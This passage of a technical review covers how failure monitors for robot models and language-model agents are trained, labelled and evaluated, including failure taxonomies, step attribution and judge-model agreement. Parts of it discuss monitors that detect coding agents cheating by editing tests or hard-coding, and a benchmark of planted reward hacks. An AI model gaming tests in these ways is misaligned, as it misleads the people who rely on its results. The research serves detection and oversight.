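The best simpler method, which compares a hidden state with similar ones from past successes and failures, had an average AUROC of 0.813 on seen tasks and 0.739 on unseen ones. Some of these AUROCs may reflect task difficulty, as with coding agents. A test on a real robot avoids that problem because each of its 13 tasks contributed 30 successes and 30 failures. SAFE-MLP had the highest AUROC there too.

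### When the failure began

A label for a whole run doesn't record when the run went wrong. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark the first irreversible mistake in videos of failed runs. On average, this mistake came 40% of the way through OpenVLA's runs and 48% of the way through π0's. Four researchers checked the marks on 76 runs, and 91% of their judgements agreed with GPT-5.2's.

SAFE-MLP nevertheless treats every moment of a failed run as a failure during training. Early moments count most because each moment's contribution is included in every later sum. In a run of 100 moments, the first enters 100 sums and the last enters one. If the failure begins 40% of the way through, about 64% of the run's training weight falls on moments before the failure.

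These labels are valid for predicting the outcome, since a run can be likely to fail before anything visible happens. They are much less suitable for detecting when something is going wrong. Park and colleagues found that, with the same network and settings, giving every moment the run's label lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with a method that looks for the moments that matter.

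Their method also uses only whole-run labels. It trains the monitor so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful run. It then treats the sharpest rise in a failed run's score as the start of the failure, and trains the monitor to give higher scores, on average, after that point than before it. On unseen tasks, its balanced accuracy was 0.834 for OpenVLA and 0.892 for π0, compared with 0.775 and 0.801 for SAFE-MLP.

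The sharpest rise came 42% of the way through on average for OpenVLA and 47% for π0, close to the marked starts. These averages don't show that the method finds the right moment in each run, because a rule that always picked the same fraction of a run could match them. But the method's alarms came slightly before the marked start on average, while SAFE-MLP's came late in three of four settings, by as much as 27% of the run's length on OpenVLA's unseen tasks.

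Better training can therefore recover some information about timing from whole-run labels, but not about the kind of failure, because this objective doesn't distinguish a dropped object from a frozen arm.

### Weak labels from the robot's movements

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) labelled individual moments rather than whole runs. They watched 500 LIBERO-10 runs from each of the three robot models and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. If it recovered and succeeded, they marked the recovery too. A successful run can therefore contain moments of failure, which a whole-run label also hides.

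Labelling moments by hand is slow, so the detector trains first on weak labels, which are rough labels that software computes from the robot's planned movements. Successive plans usually overlap in time. The inconsistency $c_t$ is the average distance between the movements in the old plan and those in the new plan for the same few moments. The other two quantities are the average size of all the movements in the plan, $r_t$, and of the ones the robot carries out, $r_t^{\text{exec}}$. The combined signal also includes a running average $E$ of each quantity:

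$$s_t = [c_t + E(c)_t] + \eta_1[r_t + E(r)_t] + \eta_2[r_t^{\text{exec}} + E(r^{\text{exec}})_t]$$

Ma and colleagues rescale this signal to run from 0 to 1 and treat higher values as stronger evidence of failure. They train the detector on it, then label by hand every moment of the runs where the detector is least certain, and continue training. This required hand labels for at most about 23 runs per robot model.

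The table gives AUROCs for separating failing moments from normal ones on unseen tasks. All rows use the same simple type of network.

| Training labels | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run labels (SAFE-MLP) | 0.766 | 0.819 | 0.647 |
| Hand labels for a few runs | 0.618 | 0.786 | 0.380 |
| Weak labels | 0.307 | 0.733 | 0.613 |
| Weak labels, then hand labels for random runs | 0.783 | 0.733 | 0.639 |
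| Whole-run labels, then hand labels for uncertain runs | 0.801 | 0.803 | 0.582 |
| Weak labels, then hand labels for uncertain runs (FailureSpot) | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.630 |

FailureSpot is much better than SAFE-MLP on π0, somewhat better on π0-FAST and slightly worse on OpenVLA. Ma and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA benefits less because it plans one movement at a time, so its plans don't overlap. Training on only a few hand-labelled runs works worse than training on whole-run labels for all three models, so more precise labels don't help if there are too few of them.

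The strangest result is the 0.307 for weak labels on π0, which is far worse than chance.

### Stuck robots and erratic ones

The kinds of failure that Ma and colleagues found when they inspected the failed runs offer an explanation.

| Kind of failure | Size of movements | Successive plans | Robot model where it is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ineffective actions, such as missed grasps | Not distinctive | Very similar | π0 |
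| Stagnation | Close to zero | Little change | OpenVLA |
| Large movements without progress | Large | Less consistent | π0-FAST |

If larger movements raise the combined signal, a frozen robot looks very safe. If they lower it, a robot that swings its arm about looks safer because its movements are large, and only the inconsistency of its plans can reveal the failure. A robot that keeps missing the same grasp may look normal in both movement size and plan consistency. The weak labels work best on π0-FAST, where large, inconsistent movements are typical, and rank moments backwards on π0, where repetition is typical. OpenVLA fits this pattern less well because its AUROC is above chance for moments but below chance for whole runs.

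The weak labels were still useful on π0. Hand labels for a few well-chosen runs raised the detector's AUROC from 0.307 to 0.905, so the detector had probably learned relevant features in the first stage but scored them in the wrong direction.

Agia and colleagues had already separated erratic motion from lack of progress in 2024. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes their system as combining a detector that compares the robot's successive plans with a vision-language model that answers questions about video of the robot. The detector is suited to erratic motion, while the vision-language model can check whether a smoothly moving robot is making progress.

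Gu and colleagues tested the plan-comparison detector on its own. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, its AUROC was 0.853 for π0-FAST, higher than that of either version of SAFE, but only 0.479 for π0. This difference is consistent with how the two models typically fail, though the models also differ in other ways, such as how far ahead they plan.

Unlike a weighted sum, a trained network could learn that both very small and very large movements are bad signs. SAFE also reads hidden states, where different kinds of failure may look alike. Gu and colleagues plotted π0-FAST's hidden states in two dimensions and found that failures from different tasks fall in the same region. They coloured the plot by task, not by kind of failure, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states of frozen and flailing robots both fall there. Even if one network detects both kinds, its single threshold may favour the more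 common one, as in the two-type example.

Seligmann and colleagues also use two detectors that can be trained without failed runs. One measures how inconsistent successive plans are, and the other measures how far hidden states lie from those in the robot model's training data. An alarm sounds if either score crosses its threshold. They observed that the consistency detector did well on tasks where the robot made jerky movements, and that the distance detector tended to do better on tasks where the robot retried an action endlessly or fell back on default movements.

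The combination is more reliable across tasks but isn't always better than its parts. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Robot model and real task | Consistency | Distance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, drawer | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| π0.5, kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

A second detector adds its own false alarms, so it helps only if it also catches enough failures the first one misses. Both detectors can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because its plans are consistent and its hidden states look familiar. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to catch these failures.

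### Changed images and instructions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under conditions that differed from its training data, including clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and averaged it over values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9.

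| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE with altered runs added | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

On the real robot, SAFE had a lower F1 score than a rule that always predicts failure. That rule gets a high F1 score when failures are common, but it would be useless in practice because it stops every run. The real π0 monitor was also trained on only 44 runs. Adding runs with altered images and instructions to the training and calibration data raised every score, but adding more kinds of alteration, such as new lighting and table textures, generally didn't help.

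One of their experiments produced failures that could be especially hard to detect. They told π0 to put a bowl anywhere except on the plate, and its success rate fell from above 90% to between 50% and 60%. They suspect that it sometimes ignored the negation and made the movement it had learned, which would look almost exactly like a success at the original task. They used these runs to train and calibrate monitors, but didn't report how well a monitor detects these failures.

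Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered its success rate from 57% to 17%. A linear probe similar to SAFE separated the moments just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When they shifted the image instead of covering part of it, without retraining the probe, the AUROC fell to 0.689. The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too high for new runs, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and random seed.

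The same probe raised 3.3 alarms per run on unaltered images, at a threshold set on those runs. OpenVLA fails 43% of its runs with unaltered images, so some of these alarms may have been correct, but they would still interrupt an operator frequently.

### Recall by kind of failure

None of these six papers reports recall by kind of failure in its main results. The plan-comparison detector performs so differently on π0 and π0-FAST that a blind spot is plausible, but it remains unmeasured. Two of the teams had already collected much of the data needed to measure it. Mahato and Ren's software logged wrong objects, drops and stalled progress separately, then merged them into one failure time. Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to name the type of each failure, with options such as "drop", "collision" and "wrong-object", but used only the timing.

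Even with recall for each kind of failure, we wouldn't know whether the kinds differ mechanistically, because they describe how the robot moves. A robot can freeze because it has lost sight of the object or because it has misunderstood the instruction, and these causes may need different repairs. Park and colleagues tested one repair, in which π0 generates several plans and carries out the one their monitor scores as least risky. This raised π0's success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%, but they didn't report which kinds of failure it prevented.

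## Ways to label failures by cause at scale

To measure a monitor's recall on dropped objects or frozen arms, a robot developer needs hundreds or thousands of runs labeled by type of failure. Researchers have five main ways to get such labels. They can intervene on the network, for instance by blocking attention, and measure how the output changes. They can also sample rollouts, have a judge model read each record and choose from a taxonomy (a written list of defined failure types), or use an algorithm to cluster the errors or the hidden states behind them. Finally, they can use a simple rule to approximate a label that is harder to get, as a few blood measurements do for the classes of ARDS.

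| Method | Work per failure | Evidence on reliability | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on the network | A few extra passes, with access to the weights | Errors sorted by blocking attention also differ in page views, which the label doesn't use | The label builds in some of the differences that researchers later find |
| Rollouts | Dozens of continuations | 90% of the attempts labelled pits from half as many rollouts were also pits in the fuller set | Sampling noise and lucky successes |
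| Judge model | One reading | Judges agree on visible cheating, but a review changed a quarter of the lie labels | A plausible but wrong explanation |
| Clustering | One embedding, plus a person to inspect each cluster | Separated X-rays by chest drain but missed degenerative joint disease | Clusters follow whatever varies most |
| Cheap rule | Almost none | Mislabelled 5 of 901 coding runs | Fails on cases unlike those it was built for |

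### What the labels cost

Subhnil and colleagues tested mathematics attempts at steps 0, 1, 2 and every second step after that. For a 20-step attempt, that is 12 points, or 96 continuations at 8 rollouts per point. Each continuation could run to 4,096 tokens, so labeling one failure could take up to about 390,000 tokens of new text. They also replayed a search on stored results, which needed an average of 6.6 points per attempt, or about 53 continuations at 8 rollouts per point. A judge model reads the attempt once and writes a short verdict. For 20 steps of the minimum length, it would read at least 8,000 tokens.

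Human labels also take a lot of time. For the Who&When benchmark in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts read 184 logs of failed runs by teams of language-model agents and named the agent and step responsible for each failure. They sometimes had to visit the same web pages as the agent to check whether the information was there. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

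Rare types multiply these costs. If a type makes up 1% of failures, finding 200 examples means labelling about 20,000 failures. That takes 20,000 readings by a judge model, 1.9 million continuations for 20-step attempts, or about 9,000 hours of expert time at the Who&When rate. A developer can't safely settle for far fewer examples, because the 95% margin of error on a measured recall $r$ from $n$ examples is roughly

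$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

For a recall of 50%, the margin is 7 percentage points with 200 examples and 22 with 20.

### How well labellers agree

Two labellers can agree often just because one label is much more common than the others. Most studies therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

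Jiang and colleagues had a second judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 107,035 coding runs for cheating. Its labels matched GPT-5.4's on 95.9% of the runs, a kappa of 0.90. GPT-5's review of lie labels changed about 25% of those it covered. If half of the labels were "lie" before the review and half were "lie" after it, 75% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only 0.5. The two checks were of different kinds, but higher agreement on cheating makes sense because the evidence of cheating is in the files.

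When the evidence is this easy to see, a rule can label many runs without a judge reading them. Jiang and colleagues' rule for runs that failed without changing the tests cut the judge's work by about a fifth. If the 901 runs they checked are typical, the rule missed around 200 shortcuts, compared with more than 34,000 shortcuts in the dataset.

A judge can have good overall agreement with the correct labels and still label a rare type of failure poorly. Suppose a judge catches 90% of a type that makes up 1% of failures, and wrongly assigns 1% of the other failures to it. Among 20,000 failures, it finds 180 of the 200 real examples and adds 198 false ones. The judge is right about 98.9% of the failures, yet more than half of those it assigns to the rare type don't belong there. Kappa for that type is 0.62, so a developer who reports kappa separately for each type would notice the problem.

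### Taxonomies of agent failures

The best-known taxonomy of agent failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It is based on 150 runs of systems in which several language-model agents share a task, and it has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents (such as ignoring another agent's input) and weak checking of the result. Human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 on 15 runs. A judge model, whose labels agreed with experts' at a kappa of 0.77, then applied the taxonomy to more than 1,600 runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses MAST on newer agents and reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main failure mode of each run.

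MAST misses many failures outside its original setting. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures of agent software from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs, and sorted them into 65 types. 63% of the failures fell into types with no counterpart in MAST. The researchers also inspected 50 failures individually and judged that MAST couldn't express 39. Much of this is a difference in scope, because MAST describes how agents work together and many of the GitHub failures come from tools and infrastructure.

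One of their examples shows why a transcript may not be enough to find the cause of a failure. An agent calls an outside service, gets an error and tries again. If the agent is ignoring a useful error message, the fix is to limit retries and improve the recovery logic. If the service has changed its interface, the agent's request was fine and the fix is to update the connection. The symptom is the same in both cases, and a judge without information about the interface change can easily attribute the failure to the agent.

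With so many types, people also agree less. Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.65 when labeling the type of failure in GitHub reports and 0.72 for failures described in research papers. In a pilot, before Li and colleagues clarified the borderline cases, agreement was only about 0.3–0.4. Written rules clearly help, but annotators can agree on how to apply a rule even if it doesn't identify the cause.

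In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a judge model and clustering to study 3,211 failed debates between language models, which discuss a question before answering it. The judge tagged what went wrong in each debate and sorted the tags under six broad headings. An algorithm clustered the tags that did not fit, and a second model proposed new types from the clusters. When annotators described 200 of the failures without seeing the taxonomy, 93.4% of the errors they named matched one of its detailed types. Fifty debates were enough to find all the broad types, but finding the rare detailed ones took about 2,000.

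Pitre and colleagues also had a model label errors in 500 successful debates without showing it the outcomes. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates. A judge that is told a run failed will therefore nearly always find an error to blame, whether or not that error caused the failure. The next table gives the share of debates that contained each kind of error.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
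|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Persistent wrong framing looks like a promising cause. Failure to recover has a higher share, but a debate that ends in a wrong answer has failed to recover almost by definition, so this label is little help in deciding what to fix.

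Language models can also derive a taxonomy of failures from a system's own runs. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called AdaMAST. After the taxonomy is drafted, four models apply it to five runs they haven't seen. If their average kappa is below 0.75, the method merges, adds or relabels types and tests again, for up to five rounds. The team acknowledges that agreement shows only that models can apply the types consistently, and that the types may still be incorrect.

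To check correctness, a panel of four models from different families labelled 117 runs that four software engineers had already labelled. For broad areas of failure, the panel's agreement with the engineers (kappa) was 0.682 with the AdaMAST types and 0.516 with the benchmark's own 20 handwritten categories. The AdaMAST figure fell to 0.625 when the panel was four copies of one model. Copies of a model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a label is correct.

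### Which agent and which step

A failure type doesn't tell a developer where in a long run to look. Who&When asks for the decisive error, which is a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If $Z(\tau) = 1$ means that run $\tau$ failed, and $\tau^{(i,t)}$ is the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s action at step $t$, then

$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

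If several errors qualify, the earliest one gets the label. The annotators imagined the corrected run instead of executing it. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

In 2025, the best method Zhang and colleagues tested for naming the agent responsible for a failure was right in 53.5% of logs, and the best for naming the step was right in 14.2%. Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52% of shorter logs, averaging nine steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of longer ones, averaging 29. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 longer logs, so each one counts for almost four percentage points. A developer who relied on these labels would still look at the wrong step in about half of the shorter logs and about 60% of the longer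 ones.

Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since more than one step can be a reasonable answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) reports that three experts who labeled 289 logs independently differed on the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames an early step, while an expert who accepts starting with code blames a later one. The paper therefore keeps all the labels and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them.

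A stricter definition produces more agreement. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels the point at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's role. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, the paper attributes the failure to the checker. Under the Who&When rule, the invented fact would be the decisive error because it came first. Both labels are defensible, and they lead to different fixes. On their first independent pass, the paper's annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step.

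Chen and colleagues also tested what a judge needs to see. With complete records of 220 failures, a judge that could search the log found the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs each agent had received, accuracy fell to 19%. Letting the judge re-run the system from a suspected step raised accuracy only from 30% to 33%. Saving complete logs is therefore a better first step than adding replay, at least with the models they tested.

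### Planted failures

If people and models can't reliably find the cause of a failure, researchers can create failures whose cause is known. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* does this for 54 kinds of reward hack. A coding agent wrote conversations containing specific hacks, along with harmless conversations that look suspicious, and three software engineers reviewed them. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 on whether a conversation contained a hack and 0.82 on the type. The best judge model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when given one conversation at a time and 63% when given several to compare. Comparing failures side by side may therefore be an easy way to improve a judge's labels.

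Planting an error in a run can leave traces that reveal where the error is. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with one error inserted by a benchmark's developers. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the error because of how the developers had resumed the run. A rule that picks the last step with written reasoning therefore finds the error in 99.7% of the runs, regardless of what the reasoning says.

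Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small models on these labels. Both scored at least 99.7%, while GPT-4.1 scored 59% without this training. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while judges without fine-tuning lost at most 9. The training had taught the models to detect where the reasoning ended.

Another benchmark mixes planted errors with ones that agents made on their own. The table shows how often each method raised its first alarm at the right step.

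| Method | 108 planted errors | 55 natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads only the words of the current step | 66% | 20% |
| Probe on a small model's hidden states | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% |

The probe has the best overall score only because two-thirds of the errors are planted. The kind of task may explain part of the gap between its scores on planted and natural errors, since all the coding errors were planted and most of the natural errors came from other agent tasks. On those other tasks, the gap shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, and with 68 failures Xu and Gao can't rule out that it is zero. A developer who trains on planted failures should still keep a set of natural ones for testing.

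### Groups that nobody has named

Clustering doesn't require a taxonomy in advance. *Taxi* (2026) describes a method for robots in which a vision-language model explains each failed run and an algorithm groups the explanations. *Taxi*'s own method uses embeddings and text patterns to group the individual steps of agents' runs. Because it doesn't call a language model for each step, it can process far more runs than a judge could for the same money.

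Medical imaging researchers developed the standard way to combine clustering with training. GEORGE, from Sohoni and colleagues' 2020 paper, first trains an ordinary classifier on the broad labels, then clusters the classifier's features within each class and uses the clusters as subclass labels for a second round of training. Domino, from 2022, clusters images using the classifier's errors and embeddings from a model trained on images paired with captions, so it can suggest a written description of each group.

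The second round of training in GEORGE uses GroupDRO, a method from 2019. Instead of the average loss, GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group $g$ is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; E[\ell(\theta; x, y) \mid g]$$

Suppose 90% of failures are of type A and 10% are of type B. One monitor has an average loss of 0.2 on A and 1.5 on B, and another has 0.3 on A and 0.6 on B. Both average 0.33 over all failures, so they are equally good under ordinary training. Under GroupDRO, the second is better because its worst loss is 0.6 instead of 1.5. In practice, a large network can memorise the few examples of a rare group, which brings their training loss near zero without improving recall on new cases.

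Newer methods need fewer group labels. JTT trains a model once, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. DFR keeps the network's features and retrains only its last layer on balanced data. CAPRA, the 2026 method in *Beyond Metadata*, starts from a small set of images with recorded attributes, such as age, sex and image quality. It learns to predict these attributes from the image, corrects the predicted probabilities on the labelled set, and passes the inferred groups to another training method.

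Adding CAPRA raised accuracy on the worst group in 14 of 15 comparisons across five training methods and three kinds of medical image. The exception was DFR on chest X-rays.

| Training method, chest X-rays | Balanced accuracy | With CAPRA | Worst-group accuracy | With CAPRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 65.6% | 82.5% | 48.1% | 61.4% |
| JTT | 81.0% | 78.6% | 61.5% | 66.9% |
| DFR | 89.5% | 81.0% | 77.7% | 74.5% |
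| DPE | 84.6% | 85.8% | 69.6% | 71.5% |

Inferred group labels usually help a given method, but DFR without CAPRA is the best method in the table on both measures, so choosing a better method can help more. The groups are attributes of the patient or the image, so they would keep a monitor from missing a cause of failure only if that cause correlated with one of those attributes.

Clustering hidden states has a similar limit, because they may vary most in directions unrelated to the cause of failure. Subhnil and colleagues measured how far each step's hidden state was from those of correct attempts at the same problem, to see whether the decisive step stood out. On 76 pits, the AUROC was close to chance (0.5) at every layer they tested.

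### Sparse features and attribution graphs

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret. Transcoder features are easier, because a researcher can read the texts that activate a feature and often name it. In principle, one could then sort failures by which features were active and have a person name each group.

The evidence so far is modest. Transcoder features separated capability gaps from pits better than hidden states did, but the transcoder's output is 40 to 64 times as wide. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that width alone explains part of the gain, and they didn't test a random set of features of the same size. Each new model also needs its own transcoders.

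An attribution graph has the active features as its nodes, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the output. Two wrong answers with different graphs may have arisen in different ways, which is close to what a label by cause should record. Subhnil and colleagues cite work that used such graphs to identify invalid reasoning steps, but an invalid step need not be the decisive one. Which step is decisive depends on what the model would do in other continuations, and a graph describes only one computation in one run.

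Zheng and colleagues used simpler internal signals to find the step responsible for an agent's failure. They had small language models read the Who&When logs and trained a linear probe on each model's hidden state at the end of each step. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of three prompts found the right step in 14% of the shorter logs, and the probe found it in 48%. They conclude that the model's hidden states contain information that is missing from its answers. But the probe was trained on labelled logs and the prompted model was not, and a probe can also learn where in a log mistakes usually occur.

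Their second experiment addresses part of this objection. They identified attention heads, the network's units for moving information between tokens, that focus on the faulty step. They then fed the step those heads focused on into other heads that determine the model's answer. This raised Qwen's step accuracy to 30%, so the model's attention contained at least some of the information. They still needed labelled logs to select the heads.

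### Objections to labelling by cause

Failure taxonomies transfer poorly between systems and become outdated as a system changes. AdaMAST taxonomies for six domains shared only 14% of their types on average. When Cemri and colleagues used AdaMAST to guide repeated redesigns of a system for olympiad problems, 12 of 28 failure types no longer occurred by the 92nd round. If a monitor had been trained on the old types, much of its training data would have covered failures that no longer happen.

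A failure can also have several causes. About 39% of the instances in the reward-hack benchmark have more than one type of hack. A label with a single cause loses this information, so *ASCon* (2026) uses a format that can list several faulty agents, each with its own steps and failure modes. When causes combine, the test for a decisive error can also find none or more than one. Suppose an agent misreads a date and later uses the wrong currency. If either mistake alone would ruin the answer, the run still fails after correcting just one, so neither counts as decisive. If the run fails only when both mistakes occur, correcting either one is enough, so both count. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps can pass the test and follows the convention of taking the earliest.

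The third objection is that splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each class. The reward-hack benchmark has 268 conversations with hacks and 54 types of hack, or about five conversations per type if each conversation has only one type. That may be enough to illustrate a type but not to train a probe or measure its recall. Splitting also isn't always necessary. In the coding monitors, a single label for cheating worked well for both test edits and hard-coding when the training data had plenty of each.

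A developer can keep more examples under each label by splitting failure types only when they need different repairs. AdaMAST groups its types roughly this way, by whether the fix is to change the software around the agents, change one agent's role or supply knowledge about the task. Two types that need the same repair and look similar in the monitor's input can share a label. If one of them is much more dangerous, though, the developer still needs to measure the monitor's recall on it separately.

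### A staged procedure

A developer should probably use the labels that take the most compute or expert time on a small sample, and quicker labels on the rest. They might start with 300 randomly chosen failures, which have a 95% chance of including at least one example of a type that makes up 1% of failures. Labelling them would take either 28,800 continuations, if each attempt has 20 steps, or about 140 hours of expert time. Two people should independently label at least some of the same failures, so that the developer can measure their agreement (kappa) on each common type before labelling more.

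These labels should include "unknown". A growing share of unknowns is an early sign that the taxonomy is out of date, and forcing every failure into a known type would hide that by making the taxonomy look complete. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer geographic questions, has a useful scheme for handling uncertain causes. One model proposes causes for a failure, and a second review marks each as supported, insufficient or rejected. If the evidence supports none of them, the review picks the most plausible one but marks it as low-confidence. People then check the results.

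The next stage is to train a cheap labeller on the sample and use it to look for rare types of failure. Suppose type B makes up 1% of failures, and the labeller flags 2% of all failures as type B and catches 80% of the real ones. To collect 200 real examples, the developer runs it on 25,000 failures and sends only the 500 flagged ones for expensive labelling. Without the labeller, about 20,000 failures would need expensive labelling. Some types need only a simple rule. AdaMAST detects premature stopping from the length of a run and loops from the number of retries.

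This saving can bias the measured recall, because the 200 examples are the ones the cheap labeller could recognise. If the monitor catches 90% of them but only 10% of the 50 type B failures that the labeller missed, its true recall on type B is 74%, but the developer would report 90%. A random sample of the unflagged failures can reveal the problem, but only about one in 490 of them is type B, so labelling 1,000 more would find about two. The developer should therefore treat the measured recall on a rare type as an upper estimate, and report it alongside recall on the common types and on the unknowns.

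The last stage tests whether the labels identify causes. If they do, a repair aimed at one type of failure should remove failures of that type and leave most others. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies this test to single steps. It counts a blamed step as correct if at least one proposed repair at that step makes the run succeed, and 68% to 84% of its blamed steps pass, depending on the benchmark. Luck can inflate such figures when runs are random. If restarting from the step works 30% of the time, three useless repairs will produce at least one success 66% of the time. A fair test compares the repairs with an equal number of restarts without repairs.

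Repairs can also work when nothing in the labels suggests they would. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, even though errors in using tools or evidence had been about as common in successes as in failures. The total number of failure labels can be misleading too. In the olympiad redesigns, it stayed roughly constant from round to round as 12 types disappeared, but the system's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 84.6% to 91.9%. The developer needs to compare both the frequency of the targeted failure type and the total failure rate before and after the repair.
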